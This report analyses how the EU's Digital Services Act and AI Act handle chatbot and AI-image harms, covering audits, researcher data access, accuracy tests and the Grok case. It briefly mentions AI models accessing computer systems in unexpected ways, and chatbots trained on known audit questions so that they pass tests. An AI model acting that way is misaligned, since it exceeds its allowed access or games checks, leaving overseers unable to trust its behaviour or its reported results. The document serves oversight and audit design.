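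The rule against double punishment (*ne bis in idem*) applies when authorities set penalties. Recital 32 requires them to respect the rule and to take account of any final fine on the same provider for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate. The second authority therefore could not simply add its own maximum fine to the first authority's.

Whether a company can be punished under both laws depends largely on what counts as the same conduct. Releasing an image tool without safeguards and failing to assess the tool's effects on a platform's users are arguably two different failures, even if the same pictures are evidence of both. An order to repair a product is not normally a punishment, so a company fined under one law may still have to make changes under the other.

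### A news chatbot under both procedures

In the earlier invented example, the video platform that added a news chatbot would have to deal with both laws. Suppose the platform's owner developed the underlying model itself, using more than 10^25 operations to train it.

In March, before releasing the model, the developers test it for harmful manipulation, as the Code of Practice requires. They happen to notice that it gets voting rules wrong twice as often in Polish as in English. Because it makes fewer errors than older models in both languages, they decide the gap isn't a systemic risk. They mention the gap in one sentence of the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office.

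In June, the platform prepares to launch the chatbot and carries out its DSA assessment. The assessment includes an overall serious-error rate of 0.5 percent but no separate rate for each language. The company relies on recital 118 to treat the assessment as also meeting the corresponding AI Act duties.

The DSA staff examine this assessment first. They may ask the AI Office for its view but don't have to. If they do ask, an AI Office official may remember the sentence about Polish. But the DSA staff can't use the Model Report in their own supervision without the company's agreement, and the chatbot launches with the fault.

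In October, a newspaper discovers that the chatbot has been giving Polish voters the wrong registration deadline. The DSA staff can now demand the error rates for every language, and the Commission can impose a fine if it finds the mitigation measures inadequate. The AI Office can investigate too, but it would struggle to find a breach because the chatbot has told users that it is a machine, nobody designed it to influence votes, and false answers probably fall outside the Act's definition of systemic risk.

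The EU therefore mostly uses the DSA instead of the AI Act to deal with false answers. Someone found and recorded the fault before release, but no rule ensured that the finding reached the people who could have acted on it.

For intimate images, however, the two laws work as a pair, because the AI Office and the DSA staff each have their own rule to enforce and neither has to wait for the other. If the chatbot can also edit photographs and users can easily make it undress people, the AI Act's ban applies to the tool, whatever the platform's DSA assessment concluded. The AI Office can act against the tool while the DSA staff deal with the spread of the pictures.

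Both laws address harmful manipulation. The developer of a model above the threshold must test for it before release, and the platform must assess its effects on civic discourse. The link between these two stages depends on the company's consent. The Commission could strengthen that link without new legislation by asking any company that wants to rely on recital 118 to let the DSA staff use its Model Report. A company that refused would have to show that it complies with each law separately. This would be more work but fair, because the company would otherwise receive credit under both laws while withholding part of the evidence from one of the teams.

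## Monitoring deployed systems

In the invented Polish example, a newspaper discovered the wrong deadline before any official did. The company could have found it sooner, because it had every answer on its servers. EU law requires some companies to review such records and report problems, but the strictest of these duties don't apply to ordinary chatbots.

### Companies' monitoring and incident reports

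The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform for as long as they are in use. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, as the law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025) explains. Because the EU has postponed the rules for election systems to December 2027, the authorities will probably receive few reports about such systems before then.

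Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a similar duty. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a reporting form and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Signatories to the Code of Practice have between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. They also agree to monitor their models after release, for example through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and privacy-preserving analysis of usage records.

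The definition of a serious incident covers four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). It does not list damage to public debate, so an information harm usually has to qualify as an infringement of fundamental rights obligations.

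A sexual deepfake of a real person has a good chance of qualifying, because making it can break data protection law. A chatbot's wrong answer about a voting deadline is much less likely to qualify. The voter may lose a vote, but the provider would have to identify an obligation that somebody infringed, and no EU rule expressly requires a chatbot to give correct polling dates. A gradual loss of trust in news will almost never qualify, because it has no date, no single malfunction and no identifiable victim.

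The Commission's draft guidance is slightly broader. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, a malfunction can include a significant drop in accuracy. An update that doubled a party chatbot's error rate would therefore be a malfunction, though it would still have to lead to one of the four harms. A chatbot that had misled 12 percent of voters since its launch would show no drop in accuracy.

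The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* lists early detection of risks as an aim of Article 73. For false answers, a reporting threshold based on error rates would serve that aim better. For example, providers could be required to report whenever more than a set share of sampled answers about voting in any language was wrong. Stein and colleagues also suggest an ombudsman to whom citizens could report harm from AI. The ombudsman could notice that five chatbots were giving the same wrong deadline, but would not hear from voters who didn't realise they had been misled.

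### Data for researchers

Researchers can look for harms that no company has reported. Article 40 of the DSA gives them two routes to the data of very large services, which Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, describes in *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). For publicly accessible data, such as public posts, a qualified researcher applies directly to the company. For internal data, a national regulator vets the researcher and then asks the company for the data. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, usually Ireland, makes the final decision.

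Under the public route, approval depends heavily on the company. X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to conference notes by the media researcher Axel Bruns. The decision that fined X bars companies from using prices to restrict research, rejecting researchers because of their affiliation or location, or forbidding scraping (automated copying of public pages) in their terms, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

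The data access route for vetted researchers opened only in October 2025, after the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) set out the procedure. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), and 77 by 1 July, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026).

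Accounts differ on whether anyone has yet obtained data this way. According to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference in September 2026 that regulators had approved no applications. The same month, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google. Weller's account is more likely to be right because it is more specific, and because the law firm Matheson had reported a few months earlier that the Irish regulator had never used its power to request data.

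In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe why their team, one of the first applicants, had its request rejected. The team wanted to study how people made money from political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. It asked for public posts and for internal material, such as the content that users had reported. It applied on 28 October 2025 and was rejected on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, for failing five of the seven conditions. The team had not proved that its members were researchers, because it had sent documents that were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

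Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and defend strict safeguards for sensitive data. They applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance, and they now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. But better applications would not remove the delay. Eighty working days is longer than most election campaigns, so vetted access is more useful for explaining a harm after the vote than for preventing it.

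Researchers must also know what to ask for. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data", and that companies tend to take it to mean aggregated, anonymised sets of numbers they have prepared in advance. Companies have to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these highly superficial. A researcher who doesn't know which clicks a search engine records can't easily write a request for them.

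### Google's AI Overviews

AlgorithmWatch's work on Google's search summaries shows how much outsiders can learn without internal data. In September 2025, the group found summaries that still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, months after he left office. A month later, political searches produced fewer summaries. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* considers whether a complaint by the group and its allies prompted the change, but the group could not find out.

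Google sent the Commission a risk assessment before the EU launch, according to MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*. Outsiders could not read it at the time, and Oliver Marsh, who leads AlgorithmWatch's technology research, called its details "mysterious". AlgorithmWatch therefore applied for vetted access in October 2025. It asked how many people still visited websites after a search and how many read the summary and stayed on Google.

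AlgorithmWatch also ran its own searches before the September 2026 elections in Saxony-Anhalt, Berlin and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* (Reuter, 2026) gives the main finding as the opacity of Google's choices about when to show an AI summary. *Google AI Overviews on Elections Found Inconsistent, Narrow* (2026), by the consultancy Renascence, puts the number of searches at 4,480. It reports that summaries appeared for some questions but not for similar ones, drew on a narrow set of sources in which YouTube was prominent, and sometimes favoured one side's framing of a political question.

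Renascence attributes these results to data rights under the DSA, but they came from Google searches that anyone can run. The searches show what Google displayed, but not how many readers clicked through to a newspaper. Answering the question in AlgorithmWatch's application requires that figure, which only Google has.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google a larger sample of 55,393 trending queries in 19 subject categories over 40 days in spring 2026. Repeated searches on this scale can reveal changes from week to week, but, as with the smaller sample, they can't measure how readers behave because the queries are automated. The Commission can demand the click records without going through the vetting procedure. In April 2026, Italy's regulator asked it to examine AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's search chatbot, after newspaper publishers complained, according to Reuters' *Italy’s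 media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026).

Outsiders also struggle to find the cause of a fault. In late October 2026, AI Mode declined to tell users in the United States who had won the 2020 presidential election. Journalists soon found that the refusal depended on location, because AI Mode answered directly when they connected through Taiwan, Russia, France or Canada. Google's separate Gemini app also named Joe Biden as the winner. Google called the refusal a technical gap, but Molloy (2026) observes in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that nobody outside the company could check this.

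### Private conversations

Researchers can search for a false post on a public platform, count how many people shared it and read the replies, and other users may correct it. A false answer in a private chat normally reaches one person, who may have no reason to doubt it. If a thousand people in Poland receive the same wrong deadline in separate conversations, only the company can see the pattern.

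Two users may get different answers to the same question because of the wording, their location or what the chatbot remembers from earlier chats. Chats are also more sensitive than posts, because people tell chatbots about their health, debts and political doubts. Stein and colleagues note that users and the firms that build applications often expect privacy from the company that runs the model.

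Article 40 will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine think its public route will cover whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That would help researchers who ask ChatGPT their own questions, but it wouldn't let them see other people's chats. Vetted researchers could in principle request figures drawn from chats. Researchers can also combine several partial sources.

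| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own questions | How the chatbot answers a known question on a given day | How many people ask that question, and what they do with the answer |
| Chats that users donate | Real wording, follow-up questions and long conversations | People who would never share their chats |
| The company's usage records | How common a topic or a known fault is | Faults the company doesn't look for, and effects outside the chat |
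| Surveys of users | What people remember and believe | Influence they didn't notice |

If outside tests found that 5 percent of Polish registration answers were wrong, and the company disclosed that it had given 200,000 such answers in October, a regulator could estimate about 10,000 wrong answers without reading any chats. The estimate would be reliable only if the test questions resembled the ones voters asked.

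### Tests of news and voting answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the broadest outside test of AI assistants' answers about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31 percent, and 20 percent had major problems with accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

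Professional journalists are good judges of whether a news summary is accurate, but they work for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers, so there is reason for outsiders to check some of the grading. The figures describe the products of mid-2025, and the companies have since replaced the models.

Later tests have produced very different rates. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). For the New York Times, the start-up Oumi checked Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 percent. The table also includes the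 October 2026 test, reported by NPR, of seven chatbots' answers about voting.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, election questions | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | Any significant problem | 45% |
| Forum AI, election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | A major problem with accuracy | 20% |
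| Test reported by NPR | An outdated or inaccurate answer on voting logistics | 13.9% |
| Oumi, February 2026 | A wrong answer to a short factual question | 9% |

Readers can't use these numbers to rank the chatbots. Forum AI's answers to election questions failed 90 percent or 36 percent of the time, depending on what counted as a failure. The failure rate also depends on the questions, since a short factual question with one settled answer is easier to get right than a request to explain a disputed policy.

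Companies have contested several of these results. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the test that NPR reported. Google responded that the Oumi study "has serious holes", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews*. Testers can easily settle some objections. If a company says that a tester used a developers' interface that lacks the usual safeguards, the tester can repeat the questions in the public app. Testers need the company's help to settle others, such as a complaint that the questions don't resemble what people ask.

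In the Oumi test, more than half of the correct summaries linked to pages that did not fully support them, and this was more common with the newer model. A supervisor who tracked only accuracy would have recorded an improvement, although readers had become less able to check the answers. When States United questioned ChatGPT and Google's AI in two rounds, accuracy also improved, but links to official sources remained inconsistent.

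Repeating the same questions with the same definitions is therefore more informative than comparing different groups' headline figures. Such tests can also change a product. AlgorithmWatch reports in *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* that its work substantially improved the reliability of Microsoft Copilot's election safeguards in German. It had much less success studying other chatbots because it couldn't get enough data.

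### Automated detectors and human review

No team of people can read every answer from a large chatbot, so companies use software to flag those that may be harmful. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful and a detector correctly classifies 95 percent of harmful answers and 95 percent of harmless ones. In a million answers, it would flag 950 harmful ones, miss 50, and wrongly flag 49,950 harmless ones, so about 98 percent of the flagged answers would be harmless.

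| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 flags (1.9 percent) are correct. The detector makes mistakes at the same rate on harmful and harmless answers, but there are 999 times as many harmless ones.

If the company blocked every flagged answer automatically, it would withhold about 53 harmless answers for each harmful one it stopped. For political questions, that would be the over-removal that critics of the DSA fear. If people instead spent one minute reviewing each flag, they would need about 848 hours, or 106 eight-hour days, for every million answers.

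The detector is still useful, because about one in 54 flagged answers is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 answers overall. If a second, equally accurate detector made its mistakes independently of the first, about 3,400 answers would trigger both, and 27 percent of those would be harmful. In practice, two detectors with similar training will often make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. A single detector that caught 95 percent of harmful answers would have to classify about 99.9 percent of harmless ones correctly for half its flags to be right.

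The number of flags is also a poor measure of how much harm occurs. If the harmful share doubled to two in 1,000, the flags would rise by less than 2 percent, from 50,900 to 51,800, and a supervisor who watched that total could easily miss the change. Reviewers who regularly checked a random sample of 1,000 flags would notice it, because the number of harmful answers in the sample would rise from about 19 to 37.

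Reviewers should also sample unflagged answers, since the detector may be missing an entire kind of harm. When misses are rare, the sample has to be large to find any. In the example, only about one unflagged answer in 19,000 is harmful.

Flags are much more reliable when faults are common. If 12 percent of a chatbot's answers to voters are seriously misleading, as in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, 72 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct. But a detector, like a human grader, needs correct answers to check against, so automated monitoring of election answers requires someone to maintain an up-to-date official source for each country.

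### The European Board's yearly reports

The European Board for Digital Services is supposed to combine company reports, research and complaints in a yearly overview. The DSA requires the Board, in cooperation with the Commission, to identify and assess the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and to set out best practices for reducing them. The first overview, published in November 2025, showed that regulators still depended on companies to flag potential problems, according to Tech Policy Press.

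Watolla argues that this first edition described risks without comparing them. It followed the order of the four categories in Article 34 and did not examine how common each risk was on different services or in different countries. It listed mitigation measures without judging whether they worked. Readers also couldn't trace many of its general claims to a particular company or study. These criticisms are well founded. The companies' differing scales make comparison difficult, but Watolla herself showed that their ratings could at least be set side by side.

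One of her criticisms, that the Board considered only risks that had already materialised, is mistaken. In the sentence she quotes, the Board says that its overview does not cover such risks. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) repeats the sentence in the second edition and distinguishes a risk of harm from harm that has occurred. The overview therefore has the opposite gap, because it catalogues possible harms but does not set out to record actual ones, which are what a supervisor would most want to learn about from monitoring.

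The second edition appeared in July 2026 and draws on reports from 23 platforms and two search engines, Google Search and Bing. It improves on the first by grouping some mitigation measures by type of service, with a separate section for search engines. The Board also includes risks that companies left out if several independent experts corroborated them. It lists risks to children among the most prominent and identifies generative AI features as one source of those risks.

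Otherwise, Watolla's main criticism still applies. The Board follows the order of Article 34, and its examples imply no ranking. It again declines to call any measure a "best" or even a "good" practice, although the law asks for best practices. A European fact-checking network still found something to use in the Board's report. EFCSN's *Elections, health, scams* (2026) notes that platforms now acknowledge disinformation as a major systemic risk and calls on them to act accordingly.

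The Board promises to identify best practices in later editions and expects stronger evidence from vetted researchers, so the delays under Article 40 also delay its work. Some comparisons can begin before this evidence is available. Liberties and EPD want companies to disclose measurable indicators so that outsiders can verify whether mitigation works. For false answers, the Board could begin by asking each search engine a standard set of voting questions in every official EU language and publishing its error rates before and after the next election.

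## What independent audits establish

If a search engine published its error rates on voting questions, readers would still need assurance that the company had counted properly. Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large service to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can see far more than outside researchers, who may wait months for a decision on their data requests. So far, auditors have mostly used this access to check companies' procedures.

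### Who chooses the auditor and what the auditor decides

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). The company chooses the auditor, checks that it is independent and competent, and signs a contract with it. The DSA excludes any firm that sold the company non-audit services such as consulting on the same matters in the 12 months before the audit, and the auditor must promise not to do so for 12 months after it. The fee may not depend on the result, and a firm may not carry out these audits for the same company for more than ten consecutive years. A firm that audits the company's accounts is still eligible.

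The company must give the auditor all necessary data, including personal data, and access to staff, premises, computer systems and test environments. It may not influence the auditor's methods or samples. The auditor must reach "reasonable" assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, and then gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each duty. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

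A company that receives anything less than a positive report has one month to adopt an implementation report explaining how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't and what it will do instead. A negative opinion carries no automatic penalty. The Commission can use it as evidence but must reach its own finding before imposing a fine.

For a newly designated service, the first audited period begins when its duties take effect, and the auditor has up to a year from that date to finish. The first audit of ChatGPT is therefore due around the end of 2027, and OpenAI could take another three months to publish it. France is due to elect a president in the spring of 2027, months before the audit's deadline.

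### Results of the first audit rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG conducts some of these audits, so it has an interest in how they look.

| Round | Services | Negative | Positive with comments | Positive | No overall opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2025 | 23 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

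These totals make nearly every company look like a failure because a single negative conclusion counts as failing. Across all the individual duties, only 11 percent of conclusions were negative in 2024 and 6 percent in 2025. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) see measurable improvements in compliance. Companies probably did fix some faults, but the second round also included four new services, and two companies had changed auditors.

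The overall opinions are also inconsistent. In 2025, X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any single duty but gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations. Facebook's and Instagram's auditors were in a similar position and gave no overall opinion. The 2025 results for individual duties are more informative.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
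|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly about decisions on content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were much more willing to fail a company for late notices than for a poor risk assessment. Unlike a risk to civic discourse, a notice has a date that anyone can check. Auditors' conclusions were 87 percent positive on the simple duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment.

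According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), companies had not published all of the 2026 reports by 1 December, so the third round has no full count yet. This round is also the first in which auditors check signatories' commitments under the disinformation code.

### Procedure, risk assessment and harm

In the earlier invented example, a video platform added a chatbot that summarises news. An auditor could ask whether the platform followed the required procedure, whether its risk assessment was sound, and whether the chatbot now misleads fewer voters.

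| Question | What the auditor would check | Do auditors answer it in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow the procedure? | Whether it finished the assessment before launch and recorded its reasons | Usually |
| Was the risk assessment sound? | Whether the pilot covered every language and the scores fit the error rates | Sometimes |
| Did harm fall? | Whether fewer readers received misleading summaries after the changes | Almost never |

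The audit regulation requires the auditor to judge whether the company identified its risks appropriately, including those specific to a language or region, and to compare how the company dealt with each risk before and after a mitigation measure. An auditor who did this thoroughly would ask the platform for its Polish error rate. But the auditor is required to test an algorithm only if they have reasonable doubts or decide that a test is necessary, so an auditor who finds the company's account convincing may never query the chatbot.

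Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first round in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and concluded that auditors had largely checked procedure. They checked whether a company had a documented process and had linked each risk to a measure. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but they didn't name a feature that should have had one, because that would have meant deciding what counts as a "critical impact".

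Evidence about harm is even scarcer. In 2025, KPMG still found gaps in how companies linked their measures to anything measurable, and Scott and Jahangir write that the 2026 documents don't address whether companies keep users safe. TikTok, for instance, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but it was unclear how many such videos the platform carried. An auditor could truthfully confirm that figure whether TikTok had labelled about 95 percent of 80 million AI-generated videos or less than 10 percent of 800 million.

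### FTI Consulting's findings on Pornhub

Some auditors reject a company's reasoning. In its 2026 risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, although EU officials wanted it to. It argued that verification would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The dispute isn't about false information, but FTI had to assess Pornhub's argument rather than just check that a document existed, and an audit of a chatbot would require the same kind of judgement.

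In March 2026, between the two audits, the Commission issued preliminary findings against the pornography sites Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos. *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the Commission found their risk assessments insufficiently thorough and objected that they gave commercial concerns more weight than the risks to children. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, stressed that the findings were not a final decision (The Star, *Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX, XVideos charged with breaching EU tech rules, risk fines*, 2026).

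The Commission had been investigating since May 2025, so the auditor can't take sole credit for these findings. Pornhub did not change its position after the first negative audit. The Commission has more leverage than the auditor because it can impose a fine.

Stripchat's experience is a reason not to rely on a clean audit. It received the only fully positive opinion of the 2025 round, but a few months later the Commission provisionally found that it had failed to protect minors. A network of digital rights activists and sex workers then reviewed the risk assessments of Stripchat, Pornhub and XVideos. None of the three fully met any of the network's nine criteria, according to MLex's *Porn platforms’ risk assessments under EU digital law fall short, report says* (2026). Timing may partly explain why the auditor and the Commission disagreed about Stripchat. The Commission used guidelines it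 published in July 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach* (2026), while the auditor was judging an earlier period.

### The dispute over benchmarks and independence

Critics complain that auditors have no agreed standard for a sound risk assessment and that they depend on the companies they audit. The lack of a standard is partly deliberate. In the recitals, the European Commission tells auditors to base their criteria on the company's own benchmarks. If the video platform's benchmark is that fewer than 1 percent of its election summaries contain a serious error, an auditor can confirm the actual rate of 0.5 percent and give a positive conclusion without deciding whether 5,000 misleading summaries a month are too many. An auditor who thinks the benchmark is too lax can say so, but the resulting conclusion, "positive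 with comments", still counts as compliance.

The best evidence of dependence comes from FTI's first-round audit of X. FTI was the only auditor to give any company a negative conclusion on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but limit their spread. FTI also criticised X for counting this policy only as a safeguard, although leaving the posts up could add to the risk.

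X declined to follow the recommendations, partly because the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI. For the next audit round, X hired a different firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation because of that investigation. Albert asks whether companies have already captured the audit system.

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Those three firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The group defends the guidance by saying that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen, which could change the conclusion. Albert suspects the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

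The regulation partly supports the group, because it lets an auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance explain why. But auditors seldom have all the evidence, and reasonable assurance does not require certainty. FTI reached conclusions on X and Pornhub while the Commission was investigating them. If other auditors always wait, the public loses an independent opinion on the companies that worry the Commission most.

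The auditors have a better defence on benchmarks. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risk to the broad wording of Articles 34 and 35 and says more guidance is needed. The results for individual duties support this explanation. The same firms, with the same clients, gave negative conclusions 43 percent of the time on notices to users but only 5 to 9 percent on systemic risk. If fear of losing clients were the main cause of leniency, they would probably have been lenient about notices too. Vague standards look like the larger problem, although they also make leniency easier to defend.

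### Outside experts for AI models

Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice test the model itself, so they come closer to measuring harm than most DSA auditors do. The developer still chooses the evaluators, and can go without them if it has searched for qualified ones and found none.

Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient or when the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts from that panel and demand access to the model, including its source code.

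This avoids letting a company pick its own examiner, but the office will probably use the power sparingly. Christoph says there are few qualified evaluators and the responsible unit is small. False answers also probably fall outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, so the experts may never test a model's answers about polling dates.

The United States has a looser, voluntary arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a December 2026 Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline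 for finishing their work.

| Outside check | Who chooses the experts | When it happens | What the experts examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA audit | The company | Every year | Compliance with the DSA |
| Code of Practice evaluation | The developer | Normally before release | The model's systemic risks |
| AI Act Article 92 evaluation | The AI Office | When information is lacking or the scientific panel raises an alarm | The model, including its source code if necessary |
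| US accord | The company | No completion date | Model safety |

The American companies' planned controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Such access is a serious risk, but an auditor who focused on it could approve a chatbot that gives voters the wrong deadline.

### A specification for auditing a chatbot

None of these checks would reliably have caught the hypothetical chatbot's errors in Polish. An audit designed for information harms would start before release and continue afterwards.

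| Requirement | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The version about to launch, with its instructions, filters and search tool | Every later version, a dated list of changes, and the logs of answers |
| Fixed questions | A first test in every language | The same test every month, every week before an election, and after each major change |
| Independent sampling | Conversations from a pilot or an earlier product | Real answers that the auditor selects at random |
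| Publication | Error rates on the day of launch | New error rates within two weeks of each test |

Access to old versions helps the auditor find the cause of a fault. If errors rise in October, the auditor can ask September's version the same questions. If that version now makes the same errors, the likely cause is a change in the voting rules or in the web pages it searches. If it answers correctly, the update probably caused the errors. The list of changes should include edits to the chatbot's standing instructions, since those caused both of Grok's failures in 2025.

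The question set has to be large enough to reveal differences between languages. Suppose 2 percent of English answers and 4 percent of Polish ones contain a serious error. The auditor needs about 1,140 independent questions in each language to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. For the EU's 24 official languages, that makes roughly 27,000 answers. Six people spending two minutes on each answer would need about a month to grade them all, so the monthly tests would need software to do most of the grading and people to check a sample.

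The questions stay the same, but someone must update the correct answers whenever the rules change. Companies may also train a chatbot on questions they know are coming, so the auditor should keep perhaps a fifth of the questions secret and compare scores on the secret and known questions. A chatbot that does much better on the known questions has probably been trained on them.

The auditor also needs a random sample from the logs, because real users ask about things that no test-writer thought of. The company should remove identifying details first, and the auditor could read the answers on the company's premises. If the error rate is much higher in the sample than in the fixed test, the test needs new questions. Together, the test and the sample can show whether voters are receiving fewer wrong answers than before.

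A regulator should choose the auditor and charge the company for the work, so that the company can't replace a critical auditor with a more lenient one. The auditor should publish the error rate for each language, the number of answers it is based on, the margin of error and the version tested. The company could add a reply but not delay publication. Only the secret questions and users' conversations need to stay confidential. In the Polish example, the errors would have been public when the chatbot launched in June, four months before the newspaper found them.

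## What enforcement has achieved so far

By the end of 2025, X had completed three yearly risk reports under the DSA, and two audit firms had checked its compliance. On 29 December, X launched a feature that let users alter photographs of real people with the chatbot Grok, including by removing their clothes, as The Independent reported. The case is the best test so far of combining pre-launch duties with later supervision, because one company controlled both the model and the platform, and because many of the images were probably illegal, so the case doesn't depend on anyone's idea of good public debate.

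### Grok's images on X

Users could ask Grok's account on X to put the woman in a photo into a bikini, and the account would post the result publicly. Demand jumped on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between that day and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

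| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X launches the photo-editing feature |
| 31 December | Musk posts the picture of himself |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X |
| 8–9 January | X limits image creation to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation |
| 14 January | X adds technical blocks on undressing people |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
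| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation |
| 2 December | The EU's ban on tools that make such images begins to apply |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the 11 days to 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group judged that 101 of these showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, these counts give about three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

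The larger estimate has a sampling error of only about 30,000 images either way. The smaller estimate is based on 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The group's definition of "sexualised" casts more doubt on the estimate than its sampling does, because it includes pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group did not examine the original photos or users' requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the three million pictures may therefore show people who wanted them, as Musk evidently did, or people who don't exist.

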